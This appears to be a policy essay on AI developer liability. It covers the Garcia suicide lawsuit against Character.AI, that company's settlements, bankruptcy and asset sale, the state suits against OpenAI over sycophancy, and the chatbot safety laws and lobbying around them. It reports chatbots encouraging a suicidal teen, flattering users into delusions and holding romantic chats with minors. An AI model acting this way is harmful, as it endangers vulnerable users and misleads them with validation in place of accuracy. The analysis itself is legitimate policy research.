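A company that cares only about its own losses will still fix a harmful defect if it expects to pay for the harm later. The optimist's best reply to the record of OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI may be that courts, regulators and reporters eventually make developers bear the social costs. The strength of that reply depends on how much of those costs developers bear, and how soon. Character.AI is the best test so far because it has gone through nearly the whole sequence, from a death to a lawsuit, a ruling, a settlement and a bankruptcy.

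### What the court decided in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. He felt he had fallen in love with one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports from court documents that Setzer was messaging the bot moments before his death, and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it. Garcia alleged that the company had inadequate safeguards and did not respond properly when her son wrote about harming himself.

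Character.AI asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let most of it go ahead. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), she allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. She dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks only whether those facts would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death.

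The product claims matter because a seller can be liable for a defective product even if the victim can't prove that the seller was careless. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, Conway held that the app counts as a product only where the alleged defect arises from its design, not from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a design defect. Sycophancy is harder to classify. A flattering sentence is an expression, but the model produces it because of how the company trained it, which looks like design. The ruling doesn't settle whether sycophancy counts as a design defect, and a lot of money may depend on the answer.

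Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment, the American constitutional guarantee of free speech, barred the suit. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", which many headlines misreported as an outright rejection. Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* adds that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive such speech. The free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. The legal scholar Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the Constitution does protect what chatbots write. If higher courts agreed, most negligence claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement, and developers would bear almost none of the harm done by their chatbots' words.

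### The ban and the settlement

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors a year after Garcia sued and 20 months after her son died. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, told Bloomberg Government (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*) that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. Garcia called the change "about three years too late" in IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* and doubted that the company acted out of good citizenship. Her doubt helps the optimist's argument, which requires only that pressure works on companies that aren't good citizens.

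The ban was a real but incomplete change. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general later objected that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that it does not apply to a feature called Stories, and that the company or a purchaser could reverse it at any time. Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* reports that the New York attorney general's staff tested accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 and recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. The testers were presumably looking for such interactions, and the company disputes the attorney general's account of its safety practices.

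In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports no admission of liability in the filings, and the parties did not disclose the sums. Judge Conway then dismissed Garcia's case, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

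A secret settlement costs the company as much as a public one, but other developers learn little from it about what a similar defect might cost them. It also keeps internal documents from being shown at a trial. Another parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view", and asked Congress to preserve families' right to public court proceedings.

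The lawsuits still had consequences for the industry beyond the settlements. According to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026), the bereaved families' stories helped bring about congressional hearings and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots. The Los Angeles Times, in *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*, credits the lawsuits with prompting new chatbot laws in California. A developer that compared the cost of a fix only with the damages it might owe one family would underestimate its stake.

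### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its accounts suggest that the cause was the cost of computing rather than liability for harm to children. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, or about $7 million a month, while its total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August. Computing cost more than the company earned, even before salaries and legal fees.

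CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, and said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal trouble could also have hurt it indirectly. Its lawyer told the court that employees had "lost faith in the company's trajectory", and managers worried that it would not survive the departures. Investigations in several countries probably made it harder to raise money or find a buyer. But a company with the same computing bill and revenue would have been in serious difficulty even without the legal trouble.

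The families may not have received anything. In October 2026, more than two and a half years after Sewell Setzer's death, F-NEWS reported, citing Reuters, that the five settlements were neither final nor paid. A family that had settled with Character.AI might now have to wait for payment alongside the company's other creditors.

### Judgment-proof companies

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Character.AI listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Its two planned sales would raise $44.7 million in cash. If that were all the money available, creditors would get between 45 and 89 cents per dollar of listed liabilities, before deducting legal fees for the bankruptcy. The listed liabilities may also leave out much of what families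 and states could have won in court.

The shortage of money also weakens deterrence long before a company files for bankruptcy. A company with $45 million can't lose more than that, so it bears at most 45% of the harm if its defect does $100 million of damage, and at most 4.5% if the defect does $1 billion. A company that expects to fail anyway has even less to lose, because its shareholders will get nothing whether or not a court awards damages. But Character.AI banned minors from its main product a year before it failed, so its limited funds hadn't removed the incentive altogether.

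Much of what made Character.AI valuable was also out of its creditors' reach. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of its technology, and Business Today reports that Disney expected to spend up to $180 million over three years, or nine times the licence fee, on the 66 employees to whom it had offered jobs. Those employees are free to take the jobs and keep their pay, so only the licence fee goes towards Character.AI's debts.

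Google had made a similar arrangement in August 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal that licensed some of Character.AI's technology and brought both founders back to Google. The deal came six months after Sewell Setzer died and two months before Garcia sued. By October 2026 Character.AI had at most $100 million of assets, so nearly all the value of the deal had gone elsewhere, whether to shareholders, staff or computers. The deal preceded the first lawsuit, so it was probably not meant to keep money from victims. But someone injured by the product in 2025 would have been suing a much poorer company than the deal's price suggests.

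### Reaching Google

Google's ability to pay is probably the most important fact about the settlements. The families argued that Character.AI's founders had developed its underlying technology while working at Google. Google says that Character.AI is a separate company and that Google never had a role in designing or managing its model, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Conway allowed the claims against Google to proceed, and Google then joined the settlement. F-NEWS notes that Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google, so the families may still get most of their money from Google. How the two companies meant to divide the payments is secret.

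If companies that finance or supply a chatbot can be liable for it, they have reason to check its safety before they invest, and it matters less whether the start-up can pay damages. But courts may hold them liable for the wrong reasons. Garcia claimed, among other things, that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing. She pointed out that Google had declined to launch the founders' model in 2021, after employees worried that users would read too much meaning into its words. Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew Character.AI's product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not consider, at that stage, what anyone had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

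The objection is serious. Google's staff raised a concern and Google held the product back, as a careful developer should. If the record of this becomes the main evidence against Google, other companies may write down fewer concerns.

### The auction

On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its app and business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* values the whole bid at $32 million and names a venture fund, Octave, as the buyer's backer. The sales need a judge's approval. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the hearings are on 7 and 8 December and the sales are expected to be completed at the end of the month.

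A bankruptcy court can sell a business free of old claims against it. People with those claims must then seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner. This usually makes sense, because nobody would bid for a business with unlimited old debts, and the creditors would get less. But it also means a product can stay in use while its new owner is not liable for harm it caused before the sale. Connecticut's attorney general called the Character.AI sale a "guise to eviscerate legal liability and consumer protections", as Ryan reports. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports that the buyer came into existence on 13 November and that Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day.

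The sale includes the chat histories of adult users. Forty-two attorneys general objected, in part because some of those chats disclose self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. They also objected that the contract would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Character.AI answers that it is selling a working platform, not a database, and that no under-18 accounts will transfer. The states think the company misclassified many children as adults before it had proper age checks. If the sale goes through, the money that eventually reaches injured families may come partly from selling a business whose assets include other vulnerable people's private chats.

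The attorneys general may get more from the case than the families do, because the terms they want could protect future users even if they do nothing for past victims. They want any buyer to check ages by a more reliable method than asking for a birthday, restrict minors' chats, add safeguards for people in crisis and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They had failed to reach an agreement with Character.AI before it filed, and were negotiating again in October.

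### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI is a much better test of whether a large, solvent developer pays, but the families' suits against it are less advanced, including the 13 that a California judge has consolidated. Calvert lists the questions that the Character.AI settlements left open and OpenAI's cases also raise: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether it caused the harm, and whether the Constitution protects its words. OpenAI mainly disputes causation in its defence against Adam Raine's parents. The claims in the complaints are still only allegations.

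The rule on causation could leave a developer paying for too little of the harm, even if courts decide every other issue in the families' favor. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant *more likely than not* caused the injury. Suppose that a defect raises the risk of suicide among a chatbot's heaviest users by a quarter, so that 100 of them die where 80 would have died anyway. The defect caused 20 deaths. But if no evidence distinguishes those 20 from the rest, the chance that the defect caused any one death is only 20%, and all 100 families lose. Chat logs can provide that evidence, so the cases that succeed will tend to be those where the chatbot wrote something shocking rather than those where it gently agreed with the user for months.

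State governments can partly avoid this problem. In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) calls this the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company, and notes that Florida had filed the first such suit in June. The states come close to alleging sycophancy. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence.

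The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety. To win penalties on that claim, a state generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. The states also allege a public nuisance, meaning that OpenAI endangered the health of their residents in general, which could include people who have never used ChatGPT.

Besides penalties and damages, the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values. It would be surprising if a court granted that last order in a consumer protection suit. But even a weak claim can be expensive when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was when the states sued. Prospective investors want to know how much the suits could cost, which nobody can tell them.

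### What each rule charges for

Developers now face several kinds of legal charge, and most of them are not charges for harm as such:

| Rule | What the developer pays for | Who can collect |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence and product liability law | An injury that the plaintiff can trace to carelessness or a defect | The injured person or the family |
| State consumer protection law | Misleading customers, for example about safety | Mainly the state |
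| California's SB 243 | Missing safeguards for companion chatbots | Anyone whom the violation injures |
| New York's companion chatbot law | Missing safeguards for companion chatbots | The state |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Death, injury and certain other losses from a defective product | The injured person |

SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires an operator to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep the bot from producing sexually explicit images. An injured person can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The minimum makes small claims worth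 bringing, which helps when the harm is hard to value precisely.

But an operator can comply with all of this without making its model less flattering. The law requires a hotline number for a suicidal user, but not that the chatbot disagree with a man who thinks he has discovered a world-changing formula. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis procedure and regular reminders for adults as well as children, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. According to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*, further chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

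Europe comes closer to making developers pay for the harm itself. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product. Victims don't have to prove negligence. The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a user with a diagnosed psychosis could claim without any physical injury. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or its effect, a court can presume it, provided that the victim shows it is likely. Companies can't contract out of liability, and injured people can claim even if they aren't customers.

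The directive still excludes ordinary distress and a failed marriage, which are not medically recognised conditions. Its preamble also states that invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, so a woman whose photograph Grok edited to make her appear undressed would need a diagnosis or a claim under another law. A developer can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would hardly work for sycophancy, which researchers have been measuring for years.

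The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that liability without fault could make society worse off by discouraging AI systems whose large benefits are less visible than the injuries. A developer whose chatbot comforts a million people can't charge them much for that comfort, and if it must pay in full for everyone the chatbot harms, it may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. The argument is weaker when the developer could fix the defect and keep the comfort, because the fix is then the cheapest response to liability.

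### Insurers step back

Insurance could in principle make up for a start-up's lack of assets. The insurer would pay the victims and charge careless developers more, giving them a reason to improve before anything went wrong. But some insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a very broad AI exclusion for several types of business policy.

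An insurance exclusion raises the private stakes for rich companies but not for poor ones. OpenAI or Google would have to pay an uninsured claim itself. A small developer without cover has less money for victims to collect, and its owners lose no more than they would have lost anyway. Liability therefore has the least effect on companion apps from small start-ups, which were among the least restrained when the Wall Street Journal investigated Meta.

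### Thresholds for mass harm

Laws on the most capable AI models address harm on a much larger scale. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in *a single incident*. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

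The high estimate given earlier was that delusions leave 28,000 people lastingly worse off in a year. That is 560 times the law's threshold, but each case would be a separate incident, and none would be of a kind the law lists. The chronic harm from a popular chatbot could therefore be as large as that of a catastrophe without meeting the legal definition of one.

Company frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not sycophancy. One sensible reason to keep such frameworks narrow is that a team watching for engineered pandemics shouldn't spend its time on sycophancy. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its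 standard pre-release tests in October 2025. But if a company describes its framework as its answer to "AI risk", a reader could easily suppose that it covers the harms people have sued over.

### How much comes back to the developer

Nobody has measured how much the share of harm that developers pay for has risen. Suppose that, for the defect that does $100 million of harm a year, $20 million is deaths and severe breakdowns with damning chat logs, $50 million is milder or slower harm to users, and $30 million falls on outsiders such as relatives and colleagues. If the developer now expects to pay for 40% of the first kind, 5% of the second and none of the third, it expects to pay $10.5 million. These percentages are guesses. Before Garcia sued, a developer could reasonably have expected to pay almost nothing.

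That $10.5 million would be just enough to make the $9 million fix worthwhile for a developer without rivals. It is far less than the $45 million that the fix costs if rivals keep the defect and take the developer's customers. If the $10.5 million falls due three years later and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, it counts for only $7.9 million today. That is less than the $9 million fix, so even a developer without rivals leaves the defect alone. Character.AI's legal claims came due more than three years after it released its chatbots to the public in 2022.

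Publicity works much faster than the courts. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days of users mocking it, and Meta changed its chatbots before the Journal published its article about them. But reporters need a story, such as absurd flattery or sexual conversations with children. They would find little to photograph or quote in a chatbot that makes millions of people slightly more sure of themselves in their quarrels.

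The law has probably raised developers' costs most for harm to children, where the victims are sympathetic, the logs survive and several kinds of authorities take an interest. It has raised them much less for harm to adults who become delusional, because they have to prove what they would have been like without the chatbot. Developers still pay almost nothing for small harms to many users, or for harm to the people around users.

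A Pigouvian tax would not depend on anyone suing. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that governments could use existing collection and audit systems. The revenue could pay for oversight or for a database of chatbot-related mental health incidents. They warn that the taxed activity has to be measurable, and electricity and water use are far easier to measure than psychological harm. A tax on a chatbot's electricity would be simple to collect, but the developer would owe the same amount whether or not it fixed the flattery.

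## How can an observer tell reasonable triage from competitive tolerance?

To tell justified acceptance of a defect from ordinary neglect or competitive tolerance, an observer would need to know how much harm the defect does, how much of that harm the developer expects to pay for, and how many customers the developer fears losing to rivals. Outsiders seldom know these figures, but they can often see how a developer responds when its circumstances change. Developers that leave a defect alone for different reasons should respond differently.

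### Estimating the harm from outside

An observer should first estimate how much harm the defect causes. Leaving a defect that causes $8 million in harm is justified if fixing it would cost society $15 million, whatever the developer's motives. The estimate should rest on data the developer doesn't control, because a company chooses what to count and what to publish. OpenAI, for example, published how much the rate of bad replies to suicidal users had fallen, but not what the rate had been.

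Grok was unusually easy to study because it posted its pictures in public, where a campaign group and a newspaper could each estimate how many there were. Conversations with a companion chatbot are private, so outsiders depend on surveys, lawsuits and the few logs that users share. California has started to change this with SB 243, a 2025 chatbot law that requires operators to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. SB 1119, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, passed the legislature in August 2026 and would add independent audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the July version also included a public channel for reporting incidents and a way for academics to study anonymised audit data. The audits would cover children's safety, so they would not help anyone estimate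 how many adults become deluded.

The main problem with outside data is that people report more harm when it is in the news. If reports of delusions linked to chatbots double after a television documentary, the number of delusions may not have changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same test on every new version of a model, though the test measures what the chatbot writes, not what happens to its users.

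### Did the fix follow the discovery or the cost?

A developer that cared about everyone's losses would start on a fix when it learned of a serious harm, while one that cared only about its own would wait until the harm hurt the developer itself. Meta's safety staff objected in writing to romantic chatbots that posed as minors in January 2024, but most of Meta's restrictions came after senior executives, reporters and regulators had taken an interest. Meta didn't pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until January 2026, two years after the staff's warning.

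OpenAI's motives are harder to infer from its record. It withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, but it discovered the harm and was widely ridiculed on the same weekend, so either could have prompted the withdrawal. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers after Adam Raine's parents sued, and suggested that companies might be trying to ward off regulation.

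The main confounder is that a lawsuit brings information as well as cost, since OpenAI's executives may have learned from the complaint what ChatGPT had written to Raine. But if the complaint is right, the company already had much of this information. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content as he sent them. The dates are also hard to interpret because engineering takes time. OpenAI declared its code orange about sycophancy in the spring, months before the family sued, so at least some of the work that finished after the lawsuit had begun before it.

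The timing of a fix also can't separate ordinary neglect from competitive tolerance, because in both cases the developer waits until its own share of the harm rises. In the running example, a neglectful monopolist will fix the defect once it bears 10% of the harm, and a developer whose rivals keep the defect will fix it once its share reaches 46%.

### Binding rules and weaker rivals

A law requiring every developer to fix the defect would not reliably show which ones had been held back by competition. Those companies would make the fix, but a neglectful company would too if the penalty were large enough. Suppose all the other developers obey the law, and one that disobeys can take $36 million of profit from them. The developer that bears 10% of the harm will comply only if the fine is more than $35 million, and the one that bears 5% only if it is more than $40 million. A fine of $50 million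 makes both comply, so an observer can't infer their earlier motives from their compliance. A fine of $38 million would distinguish them, because only the first would comply, but no legislature can set a fine that precisely.

Companies' preferences about enforcement are more revealing. A company that complies but fears losing customers to rivals that don't should want the state to pursue those rivals, and should welcome audits for the same reason. A company that never wanted the fix should prefer weak enforcement for everyone.

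SB 243 is too new to provide much evidence. In January 2026, a coalition of trade groups wrote a letter opposing SB 300, a bill that would strengthen SB 243 (TechNet, 2026). The coalition objected that SB 243 had not yet been "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced", and that the changes would treat companies that made good-faith efforts to comply the same as those that made none.

Another approach is to check whether developers behave better when they have less to fear from rivals. But companies in different competitive positions also differ in other ways. Anthropic sells largely to businesses and Meta sells advertising, so a difference in how much their chatbots flatter people may not be caused by rivalry. Weaker rivalry can also make a company behave worse when its customers dislike the defect.

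It is therefore better to compare a company with itself over time. Google's release of Gemini 3 is a useful dividing point because OpenAI didn't choose its date. Researchers could give the same sycophancy test to the versions of ChatGPT released in the year before and the year after. A rise in flattery after Google's release would suggest competitive tolerance, particularly if OpenAI's business products, where flattery wins fewer customers, showed no such rise. GPT-5.2 came out too soon after Gemini 3 to be much use in this comparison.

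### The lobbying test

Lobbying is the nearest real equivalent of the imagined vote on an industry-wide rule. A developer that would fix the defect if its rivals did too has reason to support a law requiring the fix, while one that profits from harm that falls on others has reason to oppose it.

Companies can have other reasons for opposing a bill, including ones that someone who wanted much safer chatbots could agree with. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that have worked badly for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills by August 2026, and Ambrose warns that companies could face a patchwork of rules that still fails to protect children.

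Companies can also support a bill for bad reasons. A developer that has already paid for age checks loses little if the law requires them, while its competitors may lose a lot. Or it may back a weak bill to stop a strong one. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six state bills from early 2026, three of which Google publicly supported. Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules. A company's support for a law that binds its rivals but exempts its own products isn't evidence that it wants everyone to fix the defect.

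An observer can learn more from the changes a company requests to a bill than from whether it supports the bill. A company that would fix a defect if not for competition should want fewer exemptions, because each one leaves a rival free to keep the defect. Opposition to lawsuits is less informative, since a company doing reasonable triage would also rather not pay damages.

### What companies said about the chatbot bills

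California's legislature passed two companion chatbot bills in September 2025, SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he feared might lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

Wong's *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* reports the companies' positions before Newsom decided. Meta had "concerns about the unintended consequences" of measures like AB 1064. OpenAI declined to comment on the bills. Character.AI asked lawmakers to protect users while leaving room for innovation and free expression, a request compatible with almost any position on the bills.

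Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed AB 1064 throughout. One provision of the bill addressed sycophancy directly by restricting companions from "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs" over accuracy. Aodhan Downey of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected that such "subjective" standards could bring a wave of lawsuits. His legal worry is reasonable, because there is no agreed measure of how much validation is too much. But the rule he objected to would also have required every developer to reduce the defect.

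SB 243 began as a stronger bill. In July 2025, CCIA announced that it would testify against SB 243 because the bill's definition of a companion chatbot could cover tools for tutoring or customer service (CCIA, 2025). By September, lawmakers had exempted some chatbots in video games and smart speakers, limited who would get certain notifications, and removed a requirement for independent audits. CCIA then supported the bill, and several child-safety groups withdrew their support.

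Narrowing the definition would have answered CCIA's stated objection. Removing the audits is harder to explain if the companies badly wanted assurance that their rivals would comply. But audits cost money, and the public record doesn't show which company asked for which change. Legislators also consulted the governor's office on the late amendments, according to Lima-Strong.

Meta paid for a good deal of this opposition. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don't flee* (2025) found that Meta spent $4.13 million on lobbying in California between January and September 2025, including $3.1 million paid to the Chamber of Commerce. The money covered many bills besides AB 1064, but some of it helped oppose a rule that would have bound all Meta's competitors, including the companion start-ups it may have feared.

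Start-ups opposed both bills through the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Companies with too few assets to pay for much harm would be expected to oppose the bills, but a small company that behaves well might too, because legal costs weigh more heavily on it than on a large one.

A trade group's position is a poor guide to what each member wants. Lima-Strong (2025) notes in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that TechNet thanked Newsom for the veto and counted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among its members. The following year, OpenAI supported SB 1119, a bill TechNet had raised concerns about.

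### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI became much more active in 2026. It had proposed a California ballot measure on children and chatbots, competing with one from Common Sense Media, the child-safety group behind AB 1064. In January the two merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the combined measure would require age checks, give parents more control and ban chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency. Other child-safety groups criticised the measure and the way it bypassed the legislature, and the sponsors dropped it. Lawmakers then used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

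In July a coalition of trade associations opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it. At the end of August OpenAI backed the bill, and O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, endorsed its requirements for age checks, independent audits, risk assessments before release and limits on advertising. The lobbying test predicts this of a company that would accept safeguards if everyone had to have them. The support for audits is especially informative because trade groups had welcomed their absence from the previous year's bill.

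But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with many of the same protections, on 18 August, so it had already done much of the work needed to comply when it endorsed the bill. The bill had also changed. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that lawmakers amended it on the Friday before it passed, partly to narrow when families could sue, after Altman had reportedly tried to speak to Newsom. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week, and it's unclear whether OpenAI had any part in the change. OpenAI's letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026) is dated the same Friday.

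The letter also praised lawmakers for preserving ChatGPT's memory, the feature that lets it draw on earlier conversations. The July version would have switched memory off for children unless a parent consented. OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns, and it may, but memory also makes a companion harder to leave. The July version also prohibited "excessively sycophantic" answers to children. Neither OpenAI's letter nor its public statement mentions sycophancy.

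OpenAI therefore passes the lobbying test for children's safeguards in general, but it would deserve more credit if it had spoken up in 2025, when support would have required a greater sacrifice. The test provides much less evidence about flattery of adults, which SB 1119 does not address.

### Dario Amodei's requests for restraint

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than the head of any other leading developer in asking for rules that would bind his own company. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic also raised the possibility that month of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead's *Can Frontier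 AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) notes that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to one, which gives even a sincere developer a reason to ask for legislation instead.

In July Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by more than 1,200 employees of leading developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who also signed, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him, and the prisoner's dilemma in its title is the same structure that Askell and colleagues described in 2019.

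Amodei followed this with an essay in September urging the industry to slow down, and another on 30 November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he asked for evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, and for a way to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

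All of this fits a company that wants to be more careful and fears falling behind, but also one that wants to make life difficult for its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Amodei and his colleagues were sincere. But a person can sincerely believe in a rule that suits his company, so it matters more whether the rule would disadvantage Anthropic. A power to block the most capable models would first affect the companies that build them, and Anthropic is often one of those. However, a general slowdown could also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

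The six-week delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution, since Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but the delay more believable, because a false statement in a share prospectus can be illegal. Investors clearly weren't horrified by the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But the rise doesn't show that they liked it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

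If a developer can slow down by six weeks without suffering for it, it has some room to slow down despite competition, but that doesn't mean it could slow down by a year.

Amodei's requests concern how fast the most capable models are developed and how safe they are, so they aren't evidence about why anyone tolerates a flattering chatbot. A company could be held back by competition on speed and safety and still leave flattery unfixed out of neglect.

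### Three defects classified

The table applies the tests to three defects from 2024 to 2026. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each verdict is to be right.

| Defect | Most likely verdict | Confidence | Best reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots allowed romantic talk with children | Ordinary neglect | High (80%) | Meta may have feared losing teenagers to companion start-ups |
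| GPT-4o flattered users as ChatGPT's default model, until August 2025 | Ordinary neglect | Low (50%) | OpenAI was also watching its rank against rivals, and an older model was worse at maths and coding |
| GPT-4o went on flattering subscribers after OpenAI restored it in August 2025 | Justified acceptance | Low (45%) | Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much harm it did, and subscribers could have left for a rival |

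Meta's case is the clearest because the tests give the same result. Its employees had described the danger, it made the fixes when pressure rose, its largest rivals were stricter, and it opposed a rule that would have applied to Meta and its rivals.

GPT-4o was the default model, so its flattery reached enough people that it was very probably worth fixing, but OpenAI's motives are mixed. OpenAI began work on the problem before anyone sued and released a less flattering model without waiting for a law. It had also launched the April update without a sycophancy test, because of priorities that a monopolist could have had too. If internal messages showed that OpenAI had rejected a safer candidate because it would fall behind Google on LM Arena, competitive tolerance would become the better explanation.

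The restored model had far fewer users, and many of them valued it highly, so keeping it for a while may have done more good than harm. Competitive tolerance is a close second explanation, at perhaps 35%, because OpenAI restored the model within days of protests from paying customers who could have switched to a competitor.

Competitive tolerance isn't the most likely verdict for any of the three, but this doesn't show that it is rare. An email about wanting more users is enough to suggest neglect. Establishing competitive tolerance requires evidence of what the company would have done if its rivals had to follow the same restrictions, which executives rarely write down.

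### Do small harms predict catastrophic ones?

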